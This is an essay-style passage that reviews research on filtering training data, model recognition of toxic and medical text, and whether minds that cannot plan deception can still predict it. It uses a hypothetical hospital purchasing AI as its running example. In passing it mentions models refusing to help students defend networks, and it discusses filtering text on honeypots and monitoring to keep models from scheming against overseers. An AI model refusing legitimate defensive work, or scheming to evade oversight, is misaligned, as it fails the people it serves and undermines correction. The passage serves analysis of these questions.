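Researchers have left subjects out of language models' training and tested whether the models could still recognise them. The results for toxic text, such as insults, threats and hate speech, differed from those for medicine.

### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the training text. For some models, they used a classifier to score every document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, then removed the documents above a chosen threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39% of C4, a large collection of web pages.

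At that threshold, the models' toxic output fell by an average of 52% across three measures. Their scores for telling toxic text from harmless text also fell, by an average of 5.2% across four tests. The researchers also tried the opposite filter, which removed the 8% of C4 that looked least toxic.

| Test | Unfiltered C4 | Most toxic 39% removed | Least toxic 8% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
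| Toxigen | 91.1 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 82.1 | 90.0 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 75.6 | 85.7 |

The model trained with the opposite filter scored best on all four tests, and it produced 15.6% more toxic output than the unfiltered model.

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers trained each model only once, and the paper's second set of scores for unfiltered C4 differs from this one by up to 1.9 points on the same test. The two DynaHate drops are too large to dismiss as chance. The average score also fell further each time the researchers tightened the filter, and the strictest filter lowered it by 2.7% on a second collection of text, the Pile.

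Losing so much training text could have caused the drop by itself, but the model's scores for identifying toxicity rose by 1.8% in another experiment, where Longpre and colleagues removed more than half of C4 for being badly written.

Before each test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on labelled examples from the same collection as the test. The loss on DynaHate therefore persisted even after the model had been shown what to detect. Because every model had been trained on these examples and on whatever toxic text the filter missed, the scores may understate what a model with no exposure to toxic text would lose.

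The losses were largest on DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool automatic detectors. Of the four tests, it is the closest to the hospital's problem, since a dishonest supplier also wants to escape notice. Subtlety alone can't explain the pattern, though, because Toxigen contains a lot of implicit hate speech and scores on it barely changed.

### Adding toxic text back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried the reverse. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The proportion of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models for each proportion.

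In this study, models trained on more 4chan data were better at detecting toxicity in Toxigen when given only four worked examples in the prompt. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Toxigen first, which may be why earlier exposure to toxic text made so little difference to the models' scores.

Li and colleagues also examined the models' activations with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and sorts texts by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If it sorts them well, the activations contain the distinction in an easily usable form. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the model with none. The gain was small, but the model with 4chan also had more places where a probe was highly accurate.

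To explain why exposure might help, the researchers used a toy network. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. If a unit vector vᵢ gives the direction of feature i, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j.

A feature's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The toy network had 12 features and only four dimensions, so the average entanglement could not have been lower than 0.43. Features that appeared rarely in training were more entangled than the rest, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model that has read few insults may represent them in nearly the same direction as something unrelated.

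This overlap matters when a developer steers a model by changing its activations. For example, software can find the direction that represents toxicity and push the activations away from it while the model writes. The push also disturbs any other features close to that direction, much as unlearning one item disturbs similar items.

Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity when continuing Toxigen prompts, compared with 41.4. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.6 and the clean model's to 19.8. It also did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability to predict text, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model then did better on both measures,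 with a toxicity score of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85.

The steered models were least toxic with about 10% 4chan data. Above that, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Training the models on pairs of better and worse answers gave a similar curve, with the lowest toxicity at 15%. Li and colleagues think developers would have to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment. But detection kept improving up to 25%, so the best amount of exposure for recognising something may be higher than the best amount for making the model easy to control.

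### Training only on safe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a stricter way of keeping harmful text from a model. They scored web text for harmfulness and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text in the safest category. They gave this model and one pretrained on unfiltered text the same safety training, then fine-tuned both on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

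After this, the sheltered model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests and the unfiltered one with 38.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Adding harmful material that a language model had rewritten to explain the risks lowered the rate to 33.6%. Also adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

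Compliance is only indirect evidence about recognition, because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides more direct evidence. The researchers started models on safe text and varied when they introduced rewritten or specially marked harmful material. Some models saw it from the start, others only after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one group never saw it.

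The earlier this material appeared in pretraining, the better linear probes could separate safe text from harmful text. Before any further training, when the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that never saw the material were the least safe, and those that first saw it after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. Seeing some of this material seems to help with both recognition and behaviour, but the models in which probes separated the text best weren't the safest.

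### Filtering out medicine

The most detailed test of recognition after filtering is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and they compared three filters:

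- Document filtering drops whole documents that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical words in the text, so the model reads them, but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- Token removal replaces each medical word with a marker, so the model never reads it.

All three worked well by the usual measure. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Apart from the small loss in biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects. Their answers to patients' questions were often absurd. A model trained with loss masking blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models compared temperatures, apparently taking "cold" to mean cold weather.

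Rathi and Radford then trained a linear probe on each model to label words as medical or non-medical. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models. So even if a model can't answer what causes botulism, a probe can still use its activations to identify "botulism" as a medical word.

The researchers also tested whether the models could act on this distinction. They fine-tuned the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then asked new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical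 ones. It refused fewer ordinary questions when it was trained to refuse with a single special marker instead of a sentence, so the form of the refusal may have been part of the problem.

The models trained with token filtering did much worse at distinctions within medicine. When the researchers trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, the probes were substantially less accurate on these models than on the unfiltered model. The filtered models could still tell either kind of paper from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model could.

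Document filtering did worst in the main refusal test, but its models were better than the token-filtered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. This is probably because document filtering leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. The classifier labelled only 18% of documents as medical, while about 77% contained at least one medical word. A model trained on the remaining documents could learn enough medicine to make some distinctions within it, but it would then have no sharp boundary between words it had read and words it hadn't.

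### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford suggest why medicine and toxicity gave different results. A model that never trained on medical words can learn to refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic text lacks this clue because the model has seen most of the words in harmless settings. For example, "vermin" appears in advice about barns but becomes hateful when someone applies it to their neighbours.

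Bayes' rule shows how much such a clue is worth. Suppose a model notices only whether a text contains unfamiliar words, and call this U. Its odds that the text belongs to class A and not class B become

odds after = odds before × P(U | A) / P(U | B).

The table gives some invented values for a model trained without medical words.

| Class A | Class B | P(U given A) | P(U given B) | Odds multiplied by |
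|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | Other text | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Neurology | Infectious disease | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Toxic comment | Harmless comment | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |

If 10% of texts are medical, the odds that a text is medical start at 1 to 9. Unfamiliar words raise them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Unfamiliar words don't change the odds of neurology against infectious disease, because both subjects are equally unfamiliar to the model. If 10% of comments are toxic, an unfamiliar word raises the probability that a comment is toxic only to 18%. Real models can also use other clues. A neurology paper probably mentions memory more often, and a paper on infection probably mentions travel more often. This may be why filtering weakened the ability to tell medical subjects apart without destroying it.

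The comparison between token removal and loss masking fits this explanation. Both prevent the model from learning to predict medical words, but only token removal stops it from reading them, and only token removal improved refusals. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since Rathi and Radford didn't filter toxic text. The results for toxicity and medicine may also differ less than they seem, because two of the four scores fell by less than two points after the strictest toxicity filter, so those models also kept most of their coarse recognition.

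The mistake about colds suggests a way to test Rathi and Radford's explanation within medicine. The filtered models took "cold", a familiar word with a medical meaning, in its everyday sense. If the explanation is right, filtered models should easily recognise questions about a thrombus as medical, but often miss questions about colds, strokes and shingles that contain no technical terms.

Success in these tests also depended on teaching the distinction. Rathi and Radford trained their probes on text already labelled as medical or non-medical, and fine-tuned their models on examples of questions to refuse. A good probe shows that the information is in a model's activations, but not that the model would use it without being trained to. Without such training, the model that blamed botulism on bullying gave no sign that the word was unfamiliar.

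### Which case deception resembles

Deception mostly uses ordinary words. A forged delivery note might record that forty beds arrived on Tuesday and that a porter signed for them, just as a genuine one would. In the table's terms, unfamiliar words would multiply the odds of forgery by about 1. Deception is therefore much more like toxicity than medicine, so the hospital's purchasing mind could lose even a coarse ability to recognise deception if it removes that domain from its reasoning.

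In one way, deception is harder to recognise than toxicity. People can usually tell that a comment is an insult from its words and the conversation around it. A false delivery note can match a true one word for word, so a probe given only the mind's reading of the note could not tell them apart. The mind has to check the note against something else, and the right check depends on the kind of deception. It should ask the porter if the signature may be forged, or have someone open the boxes if they may be half empty. Choosing the right check takes fine recognition, which filtering damaged even in medicine, where coarse recognition was easy.

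Some parts of the subject do resemble medicine. Auditors have technical terms for frauds, such as "lapping", which means stealing one customer's payment and using the next customer's to cover the theft. A mind that had never read such terms would find an auditing manual strange and could learn to flag it. But a cheating supplier has no reason to use the terms in an invoice. The mind might therefore refuse to process an auditor's warning but accept a forged invoice, much as models in the cyber defence competition refused to help students who were trying to protect their networks.

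Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, which a developer might filter out of training data to make a model worse at scheming against its overseers. One example is text about honeypots, which are tests that give a model a staged opportunity to misbehave. Such text has a distinctive vocabulary, so a model that had never read it might still learn to recognise it. This is less likely for scheming itself, which a model can learn about from any novel in which a character schemes.

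Even coarse recognition would help the purchasing mind, because it could ask a person to explain any story that seemed to belong to a subject it no longer understood. A plausible story about a warehouse fire, unlike a strange medical word, does not sound odd enough to prompt the question.

The purchasing mind also differs from all these models because it has already learned about deception. A filtered model may never have read some words, but the mind would still have years of experience with words such as "promise", "receipt" and "fire" after deleting its knowledge of deception. None of these studies tested recognition after deletion. Whether the mind could still recognise deception could depend on how the deletion works. A method that scrambles the mind's activations whenever deception comes up might leave a pattern that a probe could detect, while a method that makes deception look like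 ordinary business would leave nothing to notice.

### Larger models and other subjects

The filtered models in these experiments had at most 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Larger models may need less exposure to recognise a subject. Rathi and Radford found that the gap in coarse recognition shrank as models got larger, but they tested fine recognition only on models with 61 million parameters, so their results don't show whether that gap shrinks too.

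*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that size helps. It compared models trained on text labelled as safe or unsafe throughout pretraining with models given those labels only in post-training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model caught 91% of unsafe responses with early exposure to the labels and 80% without it. This advantage shrank as the models grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but it didn't disappear.

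Greater size could also undo the removal. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from material it finds with a search tool. This might restore its fine recognition of the subject, but it would also restore the ability the developer wanted to remove.

Medicine is a convenient substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure the loss. But it is unusually easy to recognise, because it has a large vocabulary of its own and nobody in these experiments was trying to disguise it. A dishonest supplier, by contrast, can rewrite an invoice until nothing in it looks strange.

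## Whether a mind trained to behave well can predict those who do not

To guard against a dishonest supplier, the hospital's purchasing mind has to predict what he will do next. The argument that excision destroys a defence assumes that a mind predicts cheating with the same reasoning it would need to cheat. Whether this is true depends on how minds predict one another, which philosophers and psychologists have debated since the 1980s.

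### Two ways to read a mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates simulation theory, one account of how people predict others, with a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines having her opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and expects her opponent to make that move. She doesn't need general knowledge about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them".

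The rival answer, called the theory-theory, is that people predict one another by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work, most of which they couldn't put into words. The chess player might know that nervous opponents like to trade queens early, and use this rule without imagining being nervous. The encyclopedia gives the extreme case of Rosanna, who can picture a banana without using her visual system. She works out what seeing one would be like from her detailed knowledge of vision.

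If the purchasing mind predicts suppliers by simulating them, it can still imagine wanting the hospital's money, but the edit leaves it unable to work out how a supplier would get it. If it relies on a theory of how suppliers behave, it may still know that some ship empty boxes, and it can check for empty boxes without planning anything. It loses this protection only if the edit also removes what it knows about dishonest suppliers, which could easily happen.

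Even a mind that relies on simulation to predict others can behave well and still predict those who do not, just as a pacifist can plan a raid but refuse to carry it out. Training that changes only what a mind wants would leave it able to simulate a cheat. The purchasing mind has a different problem because it removed its own ability to plan how to cheat.

Several theorists combine the two accounts, and a mind might well use both. Someone who has met many cheats can apply what she learned from them, but when a cheat tries something new, she may have to put herself in his place.

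### Patients who lose an emotion

If people recognise an emotion by reproducing it in themselves, someone who can no longer feel fear should have trouble seeing it in other people's faces. Goldman and Sripada argued in 2005 that this happens with fear, disgust and anger. Yousefi Heris, who rejects their conclusion, sets out the main cases. SM, a woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain, experienced fear abnormally and was poor at judging it in faces. Another patient, NK, had damage to two other brain regions, the insula and basal ganglia, and scored low on both feeling and recognising disgust. Healthy volunteers became worse at recognising anger after taking sulpiride, which blocks dopamine, a brain chemical that other research had linked to anger.

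Goldman thought simulation best explained these paired losses because they seemed specific. If people recognised fear from stored knowledge, he saw no reason for that knowledge to be in the same part of the brain as fear.

Other patients don't fit so neatly.

| Patient | Damage | Emotion | Feels it normally? | Recognises it in faces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM | Amygdala | Fear | Disputed | Poorly, unless told to look at the eyes |
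| NM | Amygdala | Fear | No | Poorly |
| EP and GP | Amygdala and nearby areas | Fear | Not reported | Yes |
| NK | Insula and basal ganglia | Disgust | No | Poorly |
| MK | Insula and basal ganglia | Disgust | Yes | Yes |
| GG | Insula | Disgust | Yes | Yes |

Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009) are sympathetic to simulation, but report in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* that half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. Recognising fear in voices may not depend on the amygdala either. According to *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, two patients could tell frightened voices from neutral ones, and one did so better than the healthy comparison group. Yousefi Heris adds that the losses were less specific than Goldman believed, since SM also underrated anger and surprise, and NK mistook disgust for anger.

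MK and GG are weaker evidence against simulation than they seem. They could still feel and recognise disgust, so they show that people can do both without those parts of the brain, not that people can recognise disgust without feeling it. A counterexample would be someone who doesn't feel an emotion but recognises it easily.

SM comes closest to being a counterexample. Researchers found that she didn't look at people's eyes unless told to, and that she recognised fear in faces normally when she did. In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concludes that the amygdala isn't necessary for feeling or perceiving fear. But Bastiaansen and colleagues doubt that SM is unable to feel fear, and if she can feel it, she isn't a counterexample either.

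SM's case suggests another way an excision could blind a mind. She could recognise fear, but she wasn't looking at the part of the face that shows it. The purchasing mind might still tell a forged signature from a real one but no longer think to compare them. A colleague could fix this with one instruction if they knew what the mind was overlooking.

Studies of larger groups provide better support for paired losses. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reviews evidence that people with psychopathy feel less fear and are worse at recognising it in faces, bodies and voices. But psychopathy has many other effects, so one loss may not cause the other.

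People with facial paralysis can't make the expressions they see, yet Bastiaansen and colleagues report no striking loss in their ability to recognise emotions. Facial paralysis resembles refusal training more than deletion, because people with it still feel the emotions they can't show.

Recognising a frightened face is also different from predicting a fraud. Goldman himself distinguished the quick, automatic reading of emotions from the slower, partly deliberate use of imagination to work out what someone believes or intends. The patients are evidence about the automatic process, but the purchasing mind needs the deliberate one to predict fraud.

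### Whether good liars catch lies

Lying is closer to the hospital's problem. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, had 51 adults play a game in groups of five or six. On each turn, one player followed a card's instruction to give either a true or a false opinion on a topic such as banning smoking in public places, and argued for it for about 20 seconds. The others judged whether the opinion was sincere. Everyone played both roles, and the most convincing speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

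The researchers scored both skills with a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of lies that judges call lies, F is the share of truths they call lies, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. This separates the ability to tell lies from truths from a general habit of suspicion. A judge who calls everything a lie catches every lie but learns nothing. The players on average called 57.1% of lies and 48.9% of truths lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.21, not much better than the 0 expected from guessing. Their overall accuracy was 54.1%.

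A speaker also has a d′, which is low when other people can't tell the speaker's lies from truths. Players who were better at judging whether others were lying also tended to tell lies that were harder to detect. The correlation between the two scores was −0.348, so one skill accounted for about 12% of the variation in the other. With 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to −0.57, and the players judged one another, which adds to the uncertainty. Neither skill was related to empathy or, among the 31 players who took an intelligence test, to IQ.

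Wright, Berry and colleagues later wrote in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) that this result needed replication. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* describes a study that found the same link among people in the community but no significant link among prisoners. The finding in prisoners doesn't support Plato's suggestion that a man who has committed many crimes is shrewd among other criminals, though it doesn't prove that the two skills are unrelated in prisoners.

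If the link is real, simulation is only one possible explanation. Wright and colleagues also suggest personality, experience, and a general ability to think about other minds. Every player in their game could lie, so the results don't show what would happen to someone who couldn't. Similarly, people who write well probably also tend to read well, but someone who loses the use of both hands can still read.

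The game also left out most of what a fraud requires. The card told players when to lie and what to lie about, so they only had to sound sincere. A dishonest supplier has to choose a lie that fits the delivery records, and the purchasing mind may never hear the supplier's voice.

### Predicting people in repeated games

Researchers can compare a language model before and after it is trained to behave better, which they can't easily do with an adult human. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 model families, testing how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game.

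In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round. Over the 20 rounds of the persuasion game, a seller who profited from every sale described a product to a buyer. In the negotiation game, players negotiated the price of a single item. The last two games were matrix games, in which each player repeatedly chooses between two options and a table gives the payoffs. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does.

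The researchers gave each model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, then read off the probability that the model gave to each possible decision. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, the prediction was

p = P(accept) / [P(accept) + P(reject)].

The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did, and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor. They excluded pairs in which either model rarely produced a valid decision or both predicted poorly. They then repeated the test on matrix games that people played only once, and on choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player.

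| Decisions predicted | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted better than aligned models in 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, but aligned models were better at predicting one-shot games and lotteries. In the bargaining game, aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, before the players had any history, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also led in the first round of persuasion and negotiation, though the margins were small enough to be due to chance.

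Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict what people would approve of instead of what they do. The two are often the same in a simple, isolated choice. In one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. Over many rounds, people hold grudges, return favours and build reputations, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

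To explain how this happens, the researchers use a formula for an idealised version of alignment training:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) is how much human raters approve of it, and β sets how close the trained model must stay to the base model. The new probability π*(x) is proportional to the right-hand side. Suppose someone has just been cheated, and the base model gives retaliation a probability of 0.7 and forgiveness 0.3. If the raters' approval makes the exponential factor five times as large for forgiveness as for retaliation, the weights become 0.7 and 1.5, and the probability of retaliation falls to 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

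Alignment differs from excision because the aligned model in the example still represents retaliation, so anyone who knew the factor of five could divide it out and recover the original 70%. If an excision had set the probability of retaliation to zero, no factor could recover the original estimate. The aligned models' success in one-shot games and lotteries also suggests that they hadn't become worse at everything.

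The formula may not explain the whole result. If training favoured forgiveness by the same factor in every situation, the model would still rank situations in the same order by likelihood of retaliation, and its correlation with human behaviour would usually fall only a little. For the correlation to drop a lot, training must distort some situations more than others, push most predictions close to 0 or 1, or make the model worse at using the history of the game.

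Rewording the prompt didn't remove the base models' advantage. In bargaining and negotiation, they won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it told the model to be selfish. If aligned models had kept an accurate theory of human behaviour and merely declined to act on it, asking for a prediction should have helped them. But win counts don't show whether the gap between the models narrowed. Each prediction also came directly from the model's next-word probabilities, so the models had no chance to reason first. A model that could write out why the player might be angry might have done better.

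Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation rose from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. However, the study covered only open-weight models, so it doesn't include the leading commercial ones.

The more serious limitation is that hardly any of these people were doing anything wrong. In the persuasion games, the models predicted the buyer's decisions, so the task was to judge how people respond to a possible liar rather than how a liar behaves. In bargaining and negotiation, they predicted whether people would accept an offer. Betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the nearest thing to misconduct, but the published totals combine that game with one about coordination. One hint that deception matters is that base models won the persuasion comparisons by 14.5 to 1 when the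 seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it, and by 2.3 to 1 when the seller didn't.

Alignment also changes more than a model's morals. For example, it can make the model's answers less varied. Shapira and colleagues checked whether prompt format explained their result, and base models still won by about 5 to 1 when both models received the same format. They didn't compare alignment with equally long training on something morally neutral, such as writing better summaries, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from learning to be good.

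### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, studied wrongdoers more directly, by asking models to play them. They took 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave each model a character's profile and a scene to continue. Another language model then looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and gave each lapse a penalty from 1 to 5. The final score was

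S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest one, and T is the number of times the character speaks.

| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. This matters for the hospital because a cheating supplier probably wants to make money, not to hurt patients. But the overall drop from paragons to villains is fairly small: for scenes of the same length, it is 0.59 points, or about one extra minor lapse per character.

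The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Yi and colleagues found that models playing villains often replaced manipulation with simple aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and hints. If a model also expected real cheats to be openly aggressive, it would probably trust a polite supplier who presented a forged delivery note.

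But a model can predict a character it plays badly, just as a theatre critic can know how Iago should behave without being able to play him. The models were told to perform, and a model that avoids writing manipulative dialogue might still recognise it. Letting the models reason before they wrote didn't help. Their average villain score was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without it.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for how poorly models play villains, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect because they didn't test base models. They point to the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training and ranked tenth or lower out of 18. Yet Qwen3-Max came last, and Claude Opus 4.1's score fell 0.45 points from flawed but good characters to egoists, close to the average drop of 0.43. Villains may simply be harder to write, since a manipulator has to seem to want one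 thing while pursuing another.

The analysis of individual traits gives mixed support. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41 and positive ones 3.16. Among villains, "hypocritical" and "deceitful" had the highest penalties, at about 3.55. But loyalty in moral paragons had a penalty of 3.43, higher than manipulativeness (3.39) or cruelty (3.33) in villains, and safety training does not obviously explain why a model would be bad at portraying loyalty.

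The scoring adds another uncertainty because the judge was also a language model. If safety training does weaken a model's understanding of villains, the judge may have the same weakness. It could mark down a portrayal of a subtle manipulator because the character seems too pleasant, or miss a lapse that a human reader would notice.

### Testing both skills in one model

A more direct test would have language models play both roles in a game like Wright and colleagues', then measure how well each model deceives and how well it detects deception. A correlation across many models would be hard to interpret, because more capable models would probably do better at both. A more informative experiment would remove only the ability to plan deceptions from one model, then compare that model with a copy that had lost an unrelated skill of similar difficulty.

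The test should include both familiar and new frauds. If the edited model can still predict the familiar ones but not the new ones, it was probably relying on remembered facts about cheats and needed its own planning to predict anything else. If it fails at both, the edit might have removed the facts too. Researchers could check this by giving the model a written description of how each fraud works. If it can then predict what the cheat will do next, it was missing information, but if it still can't, it has lost the reasoning as well.

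## When being unable to think something protects a mind

A mind that can't think certain thoughts may be harder to threaten, tempt or manipulate. This is the strongest argument for excision, and it applies even to a mind that nobody punishes for its thoughts. But it has to be reconciled with a well-known theorem that a rational mind acting alone can never expect to lose by learning something for free.

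### What free information is worth

Suppose the hospital's purchasing mind has to decide whether to pay for a delivery that nobody has counted. There is a 10% chance that goods are missing. Paying for missing goods costs the hospital £50,000, and withholding payment for a complete delivery costs it £10,000 in penalties. The expected loss is £5,000 if the mind pays and £9,000 if it doesn't, so it pays.

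A porter then offers to look over the boxes first. His report is right 80% of the time, whether or not goods are missing. Each entry in the table is the expected result of an action after a given report, multiplied by the chance of that report.

| Porter's report | Pay | Withhold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods missing | −4.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Nothing missing | −1.0 | −7.2 | −1.0 |
| Total | −5.0 | −9.0 | −2.8 |

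Without the report, the mind has to choose one action for both rows, and the better total is −5.0. With the report, it can choose the better entry in each row, for a total of −2.8. The report can't make the total worse, because the mind can still choose the same action in both rows. It would do so if the porter were right only 60% of the time, and the report would then make no difference to the total.

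The statistician I. J. Good published the general proof in 1967. If f(j, k) is the table's entry for action j and observation k, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Good also treated consulting one's own records as a kind of observation. On that view, a mind that suppresses what it already knows turns down free information, and it can expect to do at best as well as it would have done by using that information.

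The proof depends on several conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false. Looking must use no time or other resources, and the mind must then choose the best action by its present standards. Looking must also change nothing else, including what other people do. The mind must have exact probabilities too. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to minds with imprecise beliefs, such as one that can only place the chance of a shortage between 5% and 40%.

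### Temptation and thoughts that do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogues ways that true information can hurt people, but doesn't try to estimate how common they are. One is temptation, since a vivid description of a fine wine can harm a recovering alcoholic even if every word is accurate. In the theorem's terms, after reading it he won't choose the best entry in the row.

A mind with an unreliable future self has the same problem. Suppose studying the hospital's payment system would save the hospital 1 on average, but there is a 5% chance that the mind would discover a way to steal without being caught. If it would then give in 40% of the time, and a theft would lose the hospital 100, the expected loss from studying the system is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, which is more than the expected saving. By its present standards, the mind should not study the system unless it expects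 to give in less than 20% of the time.

Restraint can protect against temptation as well as ignorance can. Bostrom alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew plugged their ears with wax, which is closer to excision. The hospital could use restraint by requiring a second signature on every payment.

Thinking or knowing something can also do harm directly. Flickering images can set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Bostrom also describes two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife and were later executed after a supposedly unrelated trial. Knowing how she had died put them in danger. Mindcrime is similar, but the harm falls on the people the mind simulates.

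The purchasing mind's operator creates a drawback of this kind by punishing certain thoughts. The porter's report improves the hospital's expected result by 2.2. But if understanding the report requires a forbidden thought, and the mind cares more about avoiding the punishment than about gaining the 2.2, it will prefer not to ask the porter. Its ignorance then protects it from punishment, but its operator bears the hospital's loss of 2.2.

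### Threats that the target can't understand

Information can also hurt a perfectly rational player in a game, a situation where one side's best choice depends on what the other does. In Bostrom's example, two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma an unknown number of times and may cooperate to keep each other's goodwill. If both learn which round is the last, each has a reason to betray the other in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1999) identifies games in which this kind of harm can't happen, roughly those in which a single outcome is best for everyone.

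In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argues that "weakness is often strength". A threat works by changing what its target expects to happen, so it can't work on someone who never receives it or can't understand it. In *The Art of Commitment*, he illustrates this with Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s. British and American diplomats warned Mossadegh that his country would suffer if he didn't compromise over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, but apparently they couldn't tell whether he understood. Schelling compares their task to threatening a puppy. If the target can't understand, he writes, "the threat cannot work and you very likely will not even make it". This protected Mossadegh only from threats, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow him.

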